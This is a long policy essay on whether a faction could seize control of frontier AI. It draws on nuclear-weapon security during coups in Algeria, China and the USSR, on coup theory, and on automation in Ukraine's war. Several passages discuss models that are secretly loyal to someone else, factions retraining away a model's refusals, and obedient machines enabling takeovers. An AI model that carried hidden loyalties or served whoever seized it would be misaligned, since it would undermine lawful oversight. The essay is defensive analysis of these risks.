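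But the mission's purpose is scientific research, including research for national security, and the laboratories are spread across the country. The department also signed agreements with 24 outside organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The government owns the laboratories and their supercomputers, but private companies still train the frontier models. If those companies started storing the weights of their best models on the department's machines, the mission would be much closer to a central facility, without anyone having to seize anything.

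### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton chairs, on October 4, 2026. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice-President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles among the other members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

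The group reports to Trump and to Wiles, who is also a member. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies Clayton oversees have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should be responsible for. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, dates the start to October 15, when the group adopted its charter, so the report is due around February 12, 2027. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", and Michael took charge of building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. Under the charter, the White House can extend the group's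 work or hand its functions to a permanent agency.

On December 3, administration officials met with the companies that had signed the September pledge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The government was still relying on the companies to police themselves.

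Other government bodies have also claimed parts of AI policy. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, partly to keep its investigations from interfering with each other (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their own committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

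### What dispersed control means for factions

Control spread over agencies, cloud providers and companies is hard to seize all at once. If six bodies each hold one piece, and a faction has an independent 20% chance of capturing each, its chance of capturing all six is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%. Its chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

Much therefore depends on what a faction can do with one piece of control. One piece may be enough to block a model, but using the model to seize power would normally take several. In June, a letter from a single department was enough to shut down two frontier models worldwide, but it did not let the department run them or change whose instructions they followed.

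A faction could take over the government jobs that oversee AI one at a time. Officials who set the classified threshold decide which models the government sees early. Those who choose the approved partners decide which organisations can prepare for a new hacking tool, and whoever runs the incident-reporting system hears first when a company is in trouble. Each of these jobs looks like routine administration, so this would be bureaucratic capture across several institutions, and nobody would be clearly answerable for the result.

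Secrecy makes such a process harder to detect. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had motivated the Fable 5 order. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves a political motive, but published criteria would have let outsiders check for one.

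The same episode shows the advantage of having many parties involved. Bloomberg published the confidential letter within four days, dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a protest, and users regained access in less than three weeks. People outside Anthropic noticed because Fable 5 was a public product. If an official at the imagined facility had cut off a rival ministry's access, most of these objectors would never have heard about it.

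Dispersal offers less protection against a president, because the heads of the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency both answer to the president. Their pieces are therefore not independent, and the 0.006% figure does not apply. The companies and cloud providers are outside that chain of command, but in June Anthropic complied within hours, and Amazon had reportedly alerted officials to the problem.

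### Whether capabilities spread too fast to dominate

A related claim is that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any one holder to dominate. If several developers reach the same level within weeks, a faction that captures one of them gains little advantage, because its opponents can get most of the same capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 supports this, at least for the technique in dispute. Government control might also speed up the spread. The Cairo Review warns that when Washington restricts American models, foreign users have more reason to choose Chinese models with downloadable weights, because American officials cannot switch them off.

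The reply is that companies withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so comparisons between public models reveal little about how far they trail the best private ones. Anthropic's comparison also concerned one narrow demonstration, so it does not show that competitors could match Mythos in general.

How much this matters depends on how long a faction needs its lead to last. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, and Trump's order gives 30 days of early access. A month's lead in hacking might help a faction during a crisis, but it would be far too short to equip an army with loyal machines, which takes years in Forethought's scenario. Rapid spread therefore protects better against slow plots than sudden ones, and only if the people who would resist have enough compute to run the models that reach them.

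### Four questions that divide the views

The case for one guarded site assumes that whoever holds the site controls the AI, while supporters of soft nationalisation think a distant licensing office or cloud provider can control it. Forethought's warning depends on whether a faction would still need followers. The plans for boards, keys and auditors rely on formal authority, which will not help much if force, secrecy or technical access usually decides internal struggles. The four views also disagree about whether concentrating frontier AI in one project improves safety.

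## Whether seizing the site gives control of the AI

No faction has seized a frontier AI site, so nobody knows whether people who seized one would also control the models. The closest evidence concerns nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of political crises in France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. By the editors' count, four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons went through upheavals that affected the weapons' security or control.

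The first three countries give the best comparison, because factions there had some chance of taking a bomb, a test site or the power to launch. But Matthew Bunn warns in *Beyond Crises*, the volume's closing chapter, that for most of these cases nobody knows in detail how close the government came to losing control, who wanted the weapons, or what they planned to do with them.

### The French test in Algeria, April 1961

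In April 1961 Algeria was still French, but President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. Four generals led by Maurice Challe rebelled against this policy and took Algiers on the night of April 21. About 25,000 troops supported them. Soldiers and civilian engineers were meanwhile preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara.

Several people shared control of Reggan, much as several people would at the imagined AI facility. The colonel who ran the base answered to Paris for its operations and to the army's Sahara command for its defence. General Jean Thiry ran the tests and answered to the defence ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose engineers knew how to assemble the device. Supplies came by air from Algiers, which the rebels now held.

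Thiry received orders from both sides. Paris told him to explode the device on or after April 24, although the engineers had asked for time until May 1. Challe, a fellow air force general, telephoned and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels, according to the physicist Yves Rocard. Thiry gave a vague answer and waited. On April 23 news reached the base that the Sahara commander had joined the rebels, and his headquarters ordered every unit in the region to obey Challe. Some soldiers at Reggan openly sympathised with the coup, so the colonel kept the armoured troops out in the desert on a supposed exercise. The engineers urged Thiry to go ahead, because the heat was spoiling their instruments and they feared that the rebels would use the device as a bargaining chip.

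On April 24 a guarded convoy set out empty for the test tower, while an engineer drove the core there in a small Citroën. The base cut its lines to Algiers at 3 a.m. the next day and detonated the device at 6:05. Nobody at Reggan knew that the four generals had given up about four hours earlier. The explosion was a partial failure, with a yield of roughly 1 kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 the engineers expected.

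The conflicting orders, the change of date and the weak explosion are well documented in Sokolski and Tertrais, but sources disagree about the reason for the hurry. An American article of 1968 held that France exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, spoke to former French officials and concluded that this was false. Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on France, takes a middle position. Three former officials close to de Gaulle recalled that the president wanted to show who was in charge, and Tertrais reasons that if de Gaulle had feared the device would be captured, he would have had it destroyed at once. People at the base did fear its capture, however. Accounts also differ on whether Thiry sided with the rebels for a day or only kept both sides waiting.

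The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon. Its core and explosives were stored separately, and the machinery that joined them was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres away. They would have had to design new ways to assemble and detonate it anywhere else. Capturing Reggan would also have meant flying 1,000 or more soldiers about 1,000 miles south, when the rebels needed all six of their regiments to hold the coastal cities. Tertrais thinks their best way to get the bomb was to win the coup first, since the garrison at Reggan would then have come under their command with the rest of the army.

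### China's nuclear programme in the Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, partly to break his critics in the Communist Party. That September it split the engineers into rival factions at the 221 Factory, a centre of nuclear weapons research and production in Qinghai province. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas to a target in Xinjiang. Some observers thought the test was unauthorised, but Nie Rongzhen, who led the nuclear programme, later called it a risky "assignment", which implies that someone in authority had ordered it.

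In January 1967, a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew, set out to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had the group intercepted. The military commander in Xinjiang, Wang Enmao, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals Mao had encouraged. One chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais dates this threat to February 1967 and another to about December 1966. In Qinghai, radicals from the 221 Factory helped occupy a newspaper building, and troops killed 169 civilians when they retook it.

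On March 5 Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in Qinghai and sent the army to take over the factory. China tested its first hydrogen bomb on June 17, so the programme could still do difficult work under military control. The army had the government's authority, and the factory's engineers were still there.

There is no evidence that a faction got hold of a warhead. The government had already divided control of its weapons. An organisation called 22 Base stored the warheads and answered to a defence science commission, and the missile force had no control over them in peacetime. A faction that captured a missile unit would normally have found missiles without warheads. Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, had limited records, and it is not clear that this arrangement stopped anyone. Force around a site can also serve a more modest aim. Wang made his threat to get Mao to change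 a policy, which did not require the ability to detonate a warhead.

A later episode is more doubtful. In October 1969 Defence Minister Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the armed forces on higher alert, apparently without Mao's approval. Stokes suggests that Mao may have worried that Lin could take the nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver, another contributor, states this worry as fact, which goes further than Stokes's evidence.

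By 1969 China was moving its main warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi. Stokes thinks the unrest may have been one reason, but the government also feared a Soviet attack and had considered the area since 1958.

### The Soviet nuclear briefcases, August 1991

By 1991 the Soviet Union had a much more elaborate system, in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a portable terminal for authorising a nuclear launch, called a Cheget or nuclear briefcase. On August 18 that year, a group that included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB security service, Vladimir Kryuchkov, began a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on holiday at Foros in Crimea.

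*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) includes translated evidence that the officers in charge of Gorbachev's briefcase later gave to prosecutors. At 4:32 p.m. their lines went dead. A general who belonged to the plot told the senior officer on duty that this was as it should be and would last 24 hours. The officers took orders only from the president, but the KGB controlled the gates and the telephones. The next morning in Moscow, their commander, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. He could not reach his team until a KGB deputy chairman gave permission, and then the telephones worked. Someone erased the briefcase's memory, and that evening the officers flew with it to Moscow.

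Gorbachev thus lost the means to give a launch order, although no one had attacked a missile base. It is much less certain that the plotters gained it. Nikolai Sokov, in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, argues that once the president's briefcase went offline, the other two briefcases acquired full powers. He says that the plotters put Soviet nuclear forces on high alert on August 19, bypassing the air force commander, who opposed the coup. His evidence includes a submarine commander's recollection 20 years later and a 2011 blog post in which an aircraft navigator described the day at a base near Khabarovsk. According to the navigator, the warheads' custodians loaded them onto aircraft, and the crews received envelopes with arming codes. This is thin evidence for such an important claim, but if the navigator's account is true, the custodians released usable weapons on the orders of people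 who had just overthrown their commander-in-chief.

Tsypkin gives a nearly opposite account. After the president's briefcase disappeared, operators in Moscow switched off the other two, and the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters. Boldyrev testified that the command system could not work without the president's terminal.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, made statements that fit each version. He told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the three commanders had decided to disobey any launch order from the plotters, and called it "unsettling" that so much had depended on individuals. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, he wrote that Yazov and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, had held the power to launch for three days. Both statements could be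 true if the two men had the codes but the commanders below them would have refused to act. Moiseev's own loyalties were unclear, and the Los Angeles Times corrected a report that he supported the coup.

The plotters may also have been limited to ordering a retaliatory strike. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a launch procedure that begins when the early-warning system detects an enemy attack. Tsypkin cites a senior Soviet official who said the general staff could retaliate without the president. Other specialists believe the Soviet leader had the authority to strike first, but it is unclear whether the plotters could have used that authority.

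Soviet officials decided within weeks that the coup plotters had never controlled the strategic arsenal, but in September the Los Angeles Times reported new disclosures that raised serious doubts about this. US Senator Sam Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). The Moscow Times reported that Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that top generals and the KGB had held control of the arsenal and that the president's nuclear briefcase was not essential.

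Nobody ordered a launch, so none of these claims was tested. The coup collapsed on August 21, and Gorbachev got his briefcase back after about 73 hours. The best-documented part of the story is how he lost it, through the KGB's control of both his bodyguards and his communications. Within months, Moscow had moved both jobs to separate agencies.

### Ukraine's warheads without codes

The break-up of the Soviet Union that December left nuclear weapons in four new states. In Ukraine, the officers of the missile and bomber units had sworn loyalty to the new government by the end of April 1992. The staff of two warhead stores at air bases began to do the same in May, and the process lasted until 1993. Sokov judges, in Sokolski and Tertrais, that Ukraine then had everything it needed except the codes to arm the weapons. It was rumoured to be working on those too. Before the staff changed sides,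 their headquarters in Moscow had reportedly removed the targeting data from the cruise missiles.

Ukrainian military experts had already studied whether the weapons could deter Russia. The strategic missiles' minimum range was too long to hit Moscow, and they were aimed at the United States. To aim them elsewhere, Ukraine would have had to take over the whole command system and obtain new targeting data. Russian rocket-force experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control in nine months. The Ukrainian study still advised against trying, because the country would also have needed an expensive industry to maintain the weapons and make new ones. The United States was pressing Ukraine to give them up, and by 1996 Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia.

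### What possession gave its holders

Physical possession alone is not known to have given a faction a usable nuclear weapon in any of these cases. This is limited evidence that possession is not enough, because hardly anyone gained possession. The rebels in Algeria never had the device, and the Chinese radicals whom Nie stopped never reached the facilities. Only Ukraine held warheads for long without being able to arm them, and it was a government with its own army and missile factories rather than a faction.

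The result might have been different with older weapons. In 1960 members of a US congressional committee visited an American nuclear base in Europe and found armed aircraft with foreign pilots, guarded by one 18-year-old American with a carbine. Britain's WE-177 bombs, in service until 1998, could be armed with just a bicycle-lock key. A thief with an aircraft and a trained crew would have had most of what they needed to use either weapon. The 1960 visit led the United States to develop coded locks for its warheads. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, also writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, warn that even the best locks only delay a thief. Ukraine's position therefore owed much to the weapons' design, which prevented their guards from arming them.

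Time also limits what a captor can do. The coups in Algiers and Moscow each lasted about three days, whereas Ukraine would have needed nine months to take operational control. A faction that needed that long to learn to use what it had captured would have to hold it the whole time.

Control changed hands fastest in Moscow, where the plotters already held high office and the KGB ran the telephones. The security chief of the imagined facility is in a similar position, and could cut the head of government off from the models without moving any guards. The site commander is in a weaker position. Like Wang in Xinjiang, the commander could threaten to take over the site, but would need the engineers' help to make much use of the models.

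### From warheads to model weights

An AI model differs from a warhead at every layer of control, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

| Layer | Nuclear warheads | AI models in a central facility | Effect on a faction that seizes the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Usually spread over many stores | All the country's frontier models are in one place | Helps: one seizure reaches everything |
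| Compute | A stored warhead needs no computers to explode | The model needs chips, power and cooling | Hinders: outsiders can cut the power |
| Weights | Each warhead is in one place | Anyone with sufficient access can copy the files | Helps the faction take the model, but not keep it from others |
| Access rights | Modern warheads have built-in coded locks | Passwords protect the system, but unprotected weights run on other machines | Helps, if the faction gets usable files |
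| Staff | Specialists arm, aim and maintain the weapon | Specialists run the system, but the model can do some of their work | Helps once the model is working |
| Obedience | A warhead cannot judge who is giving the order | A model may refuse, or serve someone else | Hinders, unless the faction can retrain it |
| Legal authority | Custodians may insist on a lawful order | Staff may do the same, and designers can require approvals | Depends on the staff and the design |

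Stealing nuclear material, unlike copying an AI's weights, reduces the owner's stock, but even that loss can go unnoticed. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear fuel plant near Moscow, stole 1.5 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium in portions of 50 to 70 grams, each small enough to pass as a normal production loss. Police found the uranium by accident when they arrested his friends for something else.

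The theft of weapon designs is a closer parallel to copying weights. Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network copied three warhead designs and supplied at least one to Libya, according to Sokolski and Tertrais. The buyer of a design still has to obtain nuclear material and build the bomb, whereas copied weights are a finished model that needs only hardware to run on.

Thiry's solution would also fail if the AI had been copied. Once he had exploded the device, the rebels could not capture it. The staff of an AI facility could wipe its machines, but this would not destroy copies elsewhere, such as the backups that Forethought recommends. Those backups could help the government recover after losing the site, unless all the country's computers able to run them were there.

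In January 1990, during unrest in Azerbaijan, Soviet air force bombers flew nuclear weapons out of an airfield near Baku. A participant said anonymously that a crowd had blocked the runway and that one crew fired its cannon into the concrete to clear the way. A government cannot move an AI facility out of danger like this. It could move the model's weights much more easily than the Soviet air force moved those weapons, but the chips and the power supply would stay behind.

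This dependence on compute makes an AI site harder to exploit than a weapons store. A faction that seizes a site drawing gigawatts has to keep the power on, and the people who control the supply may be elsewhere. A faction with a stolen copy of the model might need far less power, because running a model for a small group takes much less compute than training a new one or serving a whole government. It would still need suitable machines that its opponents could not find or switch off.

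Gregory Giles, another contributor to Sokolski and Tertrais, points out that the device at Reggan could have become unreliable if the rebels had kept it without expert help. Some weapons use polonium-210 to start the nuclear reaction, and half of it decays in 138 days. Model weights do not decay, but a captured model may fall behind newer ones if the faction cannot train a successor.

A model can help whoever is using it, and this is the difference that could help a faction most. Challe could not have used the Reggan device to learn how to assemble it. A frontier model can explain unfamiliar software, write programs and find security flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. Someone who controlled one layer might therefore use the model to gain the next. A delay like Ukraine's nine months might shrink to weeks if much of it came from technical work that AI could do. However, the faction would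 first need a working model, and the defenders might have a similar one to help them stop it.

A model's holder can also use it repeatedly and in secret. Challe could have exploded his device only once, and it would have worked as a threat only if Paris knew he had it. A faction could use a captured model to analyse intelligence or plan its next appointments, and its opponents might not realise it had the model.

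A faction that seizes the site may still not control the AI if the AI refuses its orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the last obstacle to a nuclear launch may have been three commanders who would not obey. Developers can train a model to refuse orders from people without authority, though it may have to judge their authority from information that the faction controls. If the faction had the weights, enough compute and skilled engineers, it could try to train the refusals away. It would also have to consider whether the model was secretly loyal to someone else, perhaps the ousted project director.

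On this evidence, a faction that seized a central facility by force would quickly be able to deny the AI to others at that site. It could use the AI itself only if it also had working accounts, help from some of the engineers, or a way around the access controls. This is probably a smaller obstacle than Ukraine faced, because a facility in daily use has machines already running and staff already logged in. A well-designed site could make up some of the difference by locking the system when guards or operators report a seizure and requiring shared keys to reopen it.

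### Evidence that would settle the question

General Staff records could settle the historical dispute about August 1991. If they show that operators disabled the remaining briefcases, the case supports the view that plotters at the top can cut off a leader's access without gaining it themselves. The records might instead show that custodians released warheads and arming codes on the plotters' orders, which would mean that high office gave the plotters something close to usable control.

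For AI, the most useful evidence would be a timed exercise at a test facility. An independent body could give a team physical control of the site, but no credentials or help from the usual staff, and measure how long the team took to get useful work from the model. Further trials could add a few cooperative engineers, or AI assistance from outside, to see which shortened that time most. If the first team needed months, seizing the site would mainly give a faction the power to obstruct. If it needed less than three days, a faction could start using the AI within the time that the coups in Algiers and Moscow lasted.

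The exercise should also measure how long the system keeps running after its engineers leave, whether outsiders can shut it down, and whether the model's refusals survive attempts to retrain it. Results for one model might not hold for its successors, so the body would have to repeat the trials as models improved. It could report the times to the legislature while keeping the methods secret, because a full account of the weaknesses would help anyone planning a real seizure.

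## Whether a faction would still need other people

During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had much more military power than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. They planned to attack the parliament but called it off at the last moment because they were almost certain their troops would not obey. Orbach (2017) recounts this in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of political scientist Naunihal Singh's 2014 study *Seizing Power*. Obedient machines might have carried out the attack. Forethought expects such machines to replace soldiers and officials eventually, so its warning depends on how many people a faction could do without.

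### Why rulers and plotters have needed followers

Governments rely on soldiers, police and intelligence officers to enforce their decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence as AI spreads, describes how these people can limit a government by refusing orders, or by overthrowing it or letting somebody else do so if it antagonises them. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, stresses the danger that the army will do nothing. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save a dictator from an uprising.

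Plotters need followers too. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup that failed because he could not win support throughout the army, according to Powell and Thyne. Their dataset contains 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Attempts have become rarer since peaking in the mid-1960s, but they continue.

The success rate of nearly 50% applies only to plotters who acted openly. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, so someone who sounded out a few colleagues, found no support and gave up would not appear in their dataset. The chance of success for a person considering a coup is probably much lower. The dataset also excludes leaders who extend their own power, so it is a poor guide to a head of government's chances of doing so.

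Few of these cases come from countries like those that now build frontier AI. Forethought observes that soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

### Coups as coordination problems

Singh wanted to explain why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. He treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. Scholars had usually compared them to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Officers on both sides want to avoid a civil war that would ruin the country they hope to rule. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said they joined the side they thought more likely to win, out of self-interest and concern for their soldiers, and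 that their political beliefs had little to do with it.

Davidson told AXRP that soldiers may all dislike their government but keep enforcing its orders, because each expects the others to arrest anyone who rebels. An unpopular government can therefore be stable, and an unpopular coup can succeed in the same way if officers come to believe that everyone else has accepted it. This is why plotters have often used captured radio stations to announce that they have already won. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they have more influence over what the rest of the army believes.

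A failed coup can also make the next one less likely. In the mathematical model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017), officers know that a government is relatively strong once it has survived an attempt. Each officer may then expect the others to hold back, however dissatisfied they become.

Orbach finds Singh's theory useful but too dismissive of ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his statistics begin in 1950. Orbach gives three examples that fit less well:

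- In Germany in July 1944, plotters assured other officers that the whole army had joined them. Many soldiers were so devoted to Hitler that this stopped being believable once they learned he was alive.
- In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Their chances ended when the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt.
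- In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

These cases amend the theory more than they refute it, because each event also changed what officers expected other officers to do. But officers judge a claim of victory partly by what they think is legitimate. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, similarly argues that a country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one where a coup would be completely illegitimate. Plotters in the second kind of country would have to overcome a much stronger expectation that they would fail.

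Machines with a singular loyalty would not share that expectation. They would follow their commander at once, and human officers would know it.

### One officer's calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If the chance of success is p, joining is worth:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

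This is positive only when p is greater than 0.75, so the officer joins only if success looks more than 75% likely. Harsher punishment raises the threshold. If the officer would lose 9, the threshold rises to 90%.

Suppose an army has 100 units and a coup needs 30 of them, as long as the rest do nothing. If 25 units are automated and obey one commander, that commander has to win over only 5 of the 75 human-led units. Without automation, the commander would have to win over 30 of 100.

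Automation could also sway undecided officers. Suppose the leader of each human-led unit has an independent 10% chance of being someone who would join the coup whatever its odds of success. The table gives the chance that these committed supporters, together with the automated units, are enough.

| Automated units | Human-led units the coup needs | Chance that committed supporters are enough |
|---|---|---|
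| 0 | 30 of 100 | About 1 in 40 million |
| 10 | 20 of 90 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 10 of 80 | 28% |
| 25 | 5 of 75 | 88% |
| 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% |

With 20 automated units, undecided officers see a 28% chance of success and stay out. With 25, the chance is 88%, above their threshold of 75%, so they join as well.

Real officers do not decide independently, because they share grievances and watch one another, as Singh's theory emphasises. The table therefore greatly understates the danger in an army with no automated units. Its figures also depend on the machines working and the other units staying in barracks. The table mainly shows that the danger may rise suddenly, so a government that had safely automated a tenth of its army could not assume that automating a quarter would be safe too.

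### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have a related problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to overthrow its government, but a weak army leaves the state exposed to its enemies.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual account misses something: a general who seizes power must then face the same enemies. In their mathematical model, the general attempts a coup only if:

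q × (s − b) > c

Here s is the chance that the coup succeeds, and q is the chance that the general's forces then defeat the outside threat. The variable b is the general's share of the benefits under the present ruler, on a scale where ruling personally is worth 1, and c is what the general loses by attempting a coup.

As an invented example, let s be 0.75, b be 0.4 and c be 0.1. If the outside threat is weak and q is 0.75, the left side is about 0.26, so the general rebels. If the threat is serious and q is only 0.25, the left side is about 0.09 and the general stays loyal. A serious threat can therefore make it safer to have a strong army, provided the ruler knows how serious it is.

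The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the danger may give the army enough resources to make a coup attractive. The head of government in the imagined country could make the same mistake with the AI facility. The project director and the security chief would know more about foreign AI projects, and could exaggerate a rival's progress to obtain more compute, staff and authority than the real threat justified.

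A ruler with automated forces would still face the dilemma. A machine that works as intended has no ambition to rule, but someone has to train the machines, update their software and give them orders. The ruler would depend on fewer people, each with more power, and would have to trust that none of them had planted a secret loyalty in the machines. Dividing the machines among several commanders might help, but less than the rival forces that De Bruin studied, because a perfectly obedient machine would resist a coup only if its commander ordered it to.

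### What AI could replace by late 2026

The war in Ukraine provides the best public evidence on replacing soldiers with machines. Ukrainian ground robots and drones completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reported that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 9,000 front-line missions by ground robots in one month that spring, up from 2,900 in November 2025. In one assault, Russian soldiers surrendered to machines with no Ukrainian infantry present.

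However, a person still controlled the robots and drones, and Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, describe a pilot directing them from miles behind the front. Remote control protects soldiers from enemy fire, but the pilot can still refuse an order. The Decoder also cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield, meaning none that could find, select and attack a target without human help.

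AI does reduce the number of people each attack requires. The same report found that automatic guidance in the last part of a drone's flight raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Their pilots also need less skill. But in 2024 Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of a total production of about two million.

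Autonomy advanced further in 2026. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a manufacturer's account of AI driving robots along a route at the front. Driving for 17 hours is a substantial achievement, but it is a different task from deciding whom to attack. Fighting without infantry also remains difficult. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack that Russian drones stopped. Axe expected the defeat to matter little, since Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

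With AI, some intelligence work needs far fewer people. According to The Decoder, the founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian system that processes intercepted Russian messages, told researchers that it replaces 99% of the human work of transcribing and analysing them. A faction with such a system would need fewer analysts, so there would be fewer people who might notice what the faction was looking for and report it.

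Officials are harder to replace because many of them hold legal powers in addition to doing paperwork. AI can draft or recommend a decision, but Davidson told AXRP that an outsider's AI would have no formal authority to act within the government. A head of state could replace officials more easily, by moving their powers to an automated office. Forethought adds that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers much more fully, for example by enforcing the law selectively against opponents.

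The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how many people a project needs. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Even if it wrote nearly all of a company's code, people could still choose the experiments, allocate the compute and decide whether to release the model, and any of them could notice a suspicious order.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will speed up most in fields where AI can work by reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, and that progress will be slower in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A faction might therefore be able to do without AI researchers well before it could do without the people who build and test weapons.

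### The people a faction would still need

Sceptics can point out that even a faction with an excellent model would depend on a large physical economy. The owner of a facility like the one Harris and Harris proposed would need gas, turbines and people to repair them. The owner would also need to replace failed chips, through a supply chain that crosses many countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping data centers and essential parts of that chain spread across democratic countries, to prevent anyone from concentrating power.

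Robots also need a lot of upkeep. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun that held a front-line position for 45 days but needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Deccan Herald reported that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, and that soldiers must hold any trench the robots clear, or at least change the batteries. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory.

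The public would also have to cooperate. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because people in many parts of society were so dissatisfied. The soldiers could not run the country without these people. In Turkey, civilians helped defeat the coup within its first hours.

Other armed forces might fight back. Russian drones stopped 28 armed robots in Ukraine, and a faction at home might face an army with weapons as good as its own. Even if a faction gained hidden control of an automated military, which Davidson thought might be impossible, its leaders would have to rely on machines they had never tested in a coup.

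These points make it very unlikely that a faction could run a country without other people in late 2026. Forethought does not dispute this, but it cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. Even at that price, robots could replace the people a faction needs only if they could do jobs such as repairing a turbine.

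### Whether a brief advantage is enough

A faction may not have to replace everyone before it seizes power. It may only need an advantage in the right place for long enough to convince others that it has won. Forethought points out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because they prevented other forces from intervening. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

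Power-station workers can stop a new regime only by striking, and they face the same coordination problem as the officers. A worker who expects everyone else to turn up has little reason to strike alone. If the army appears to have accepted the coup, most people may keep doing their jobs, and the new rulers would keep the labour they need. The rulers could then replace workers, and even their own allies, as machines improved.

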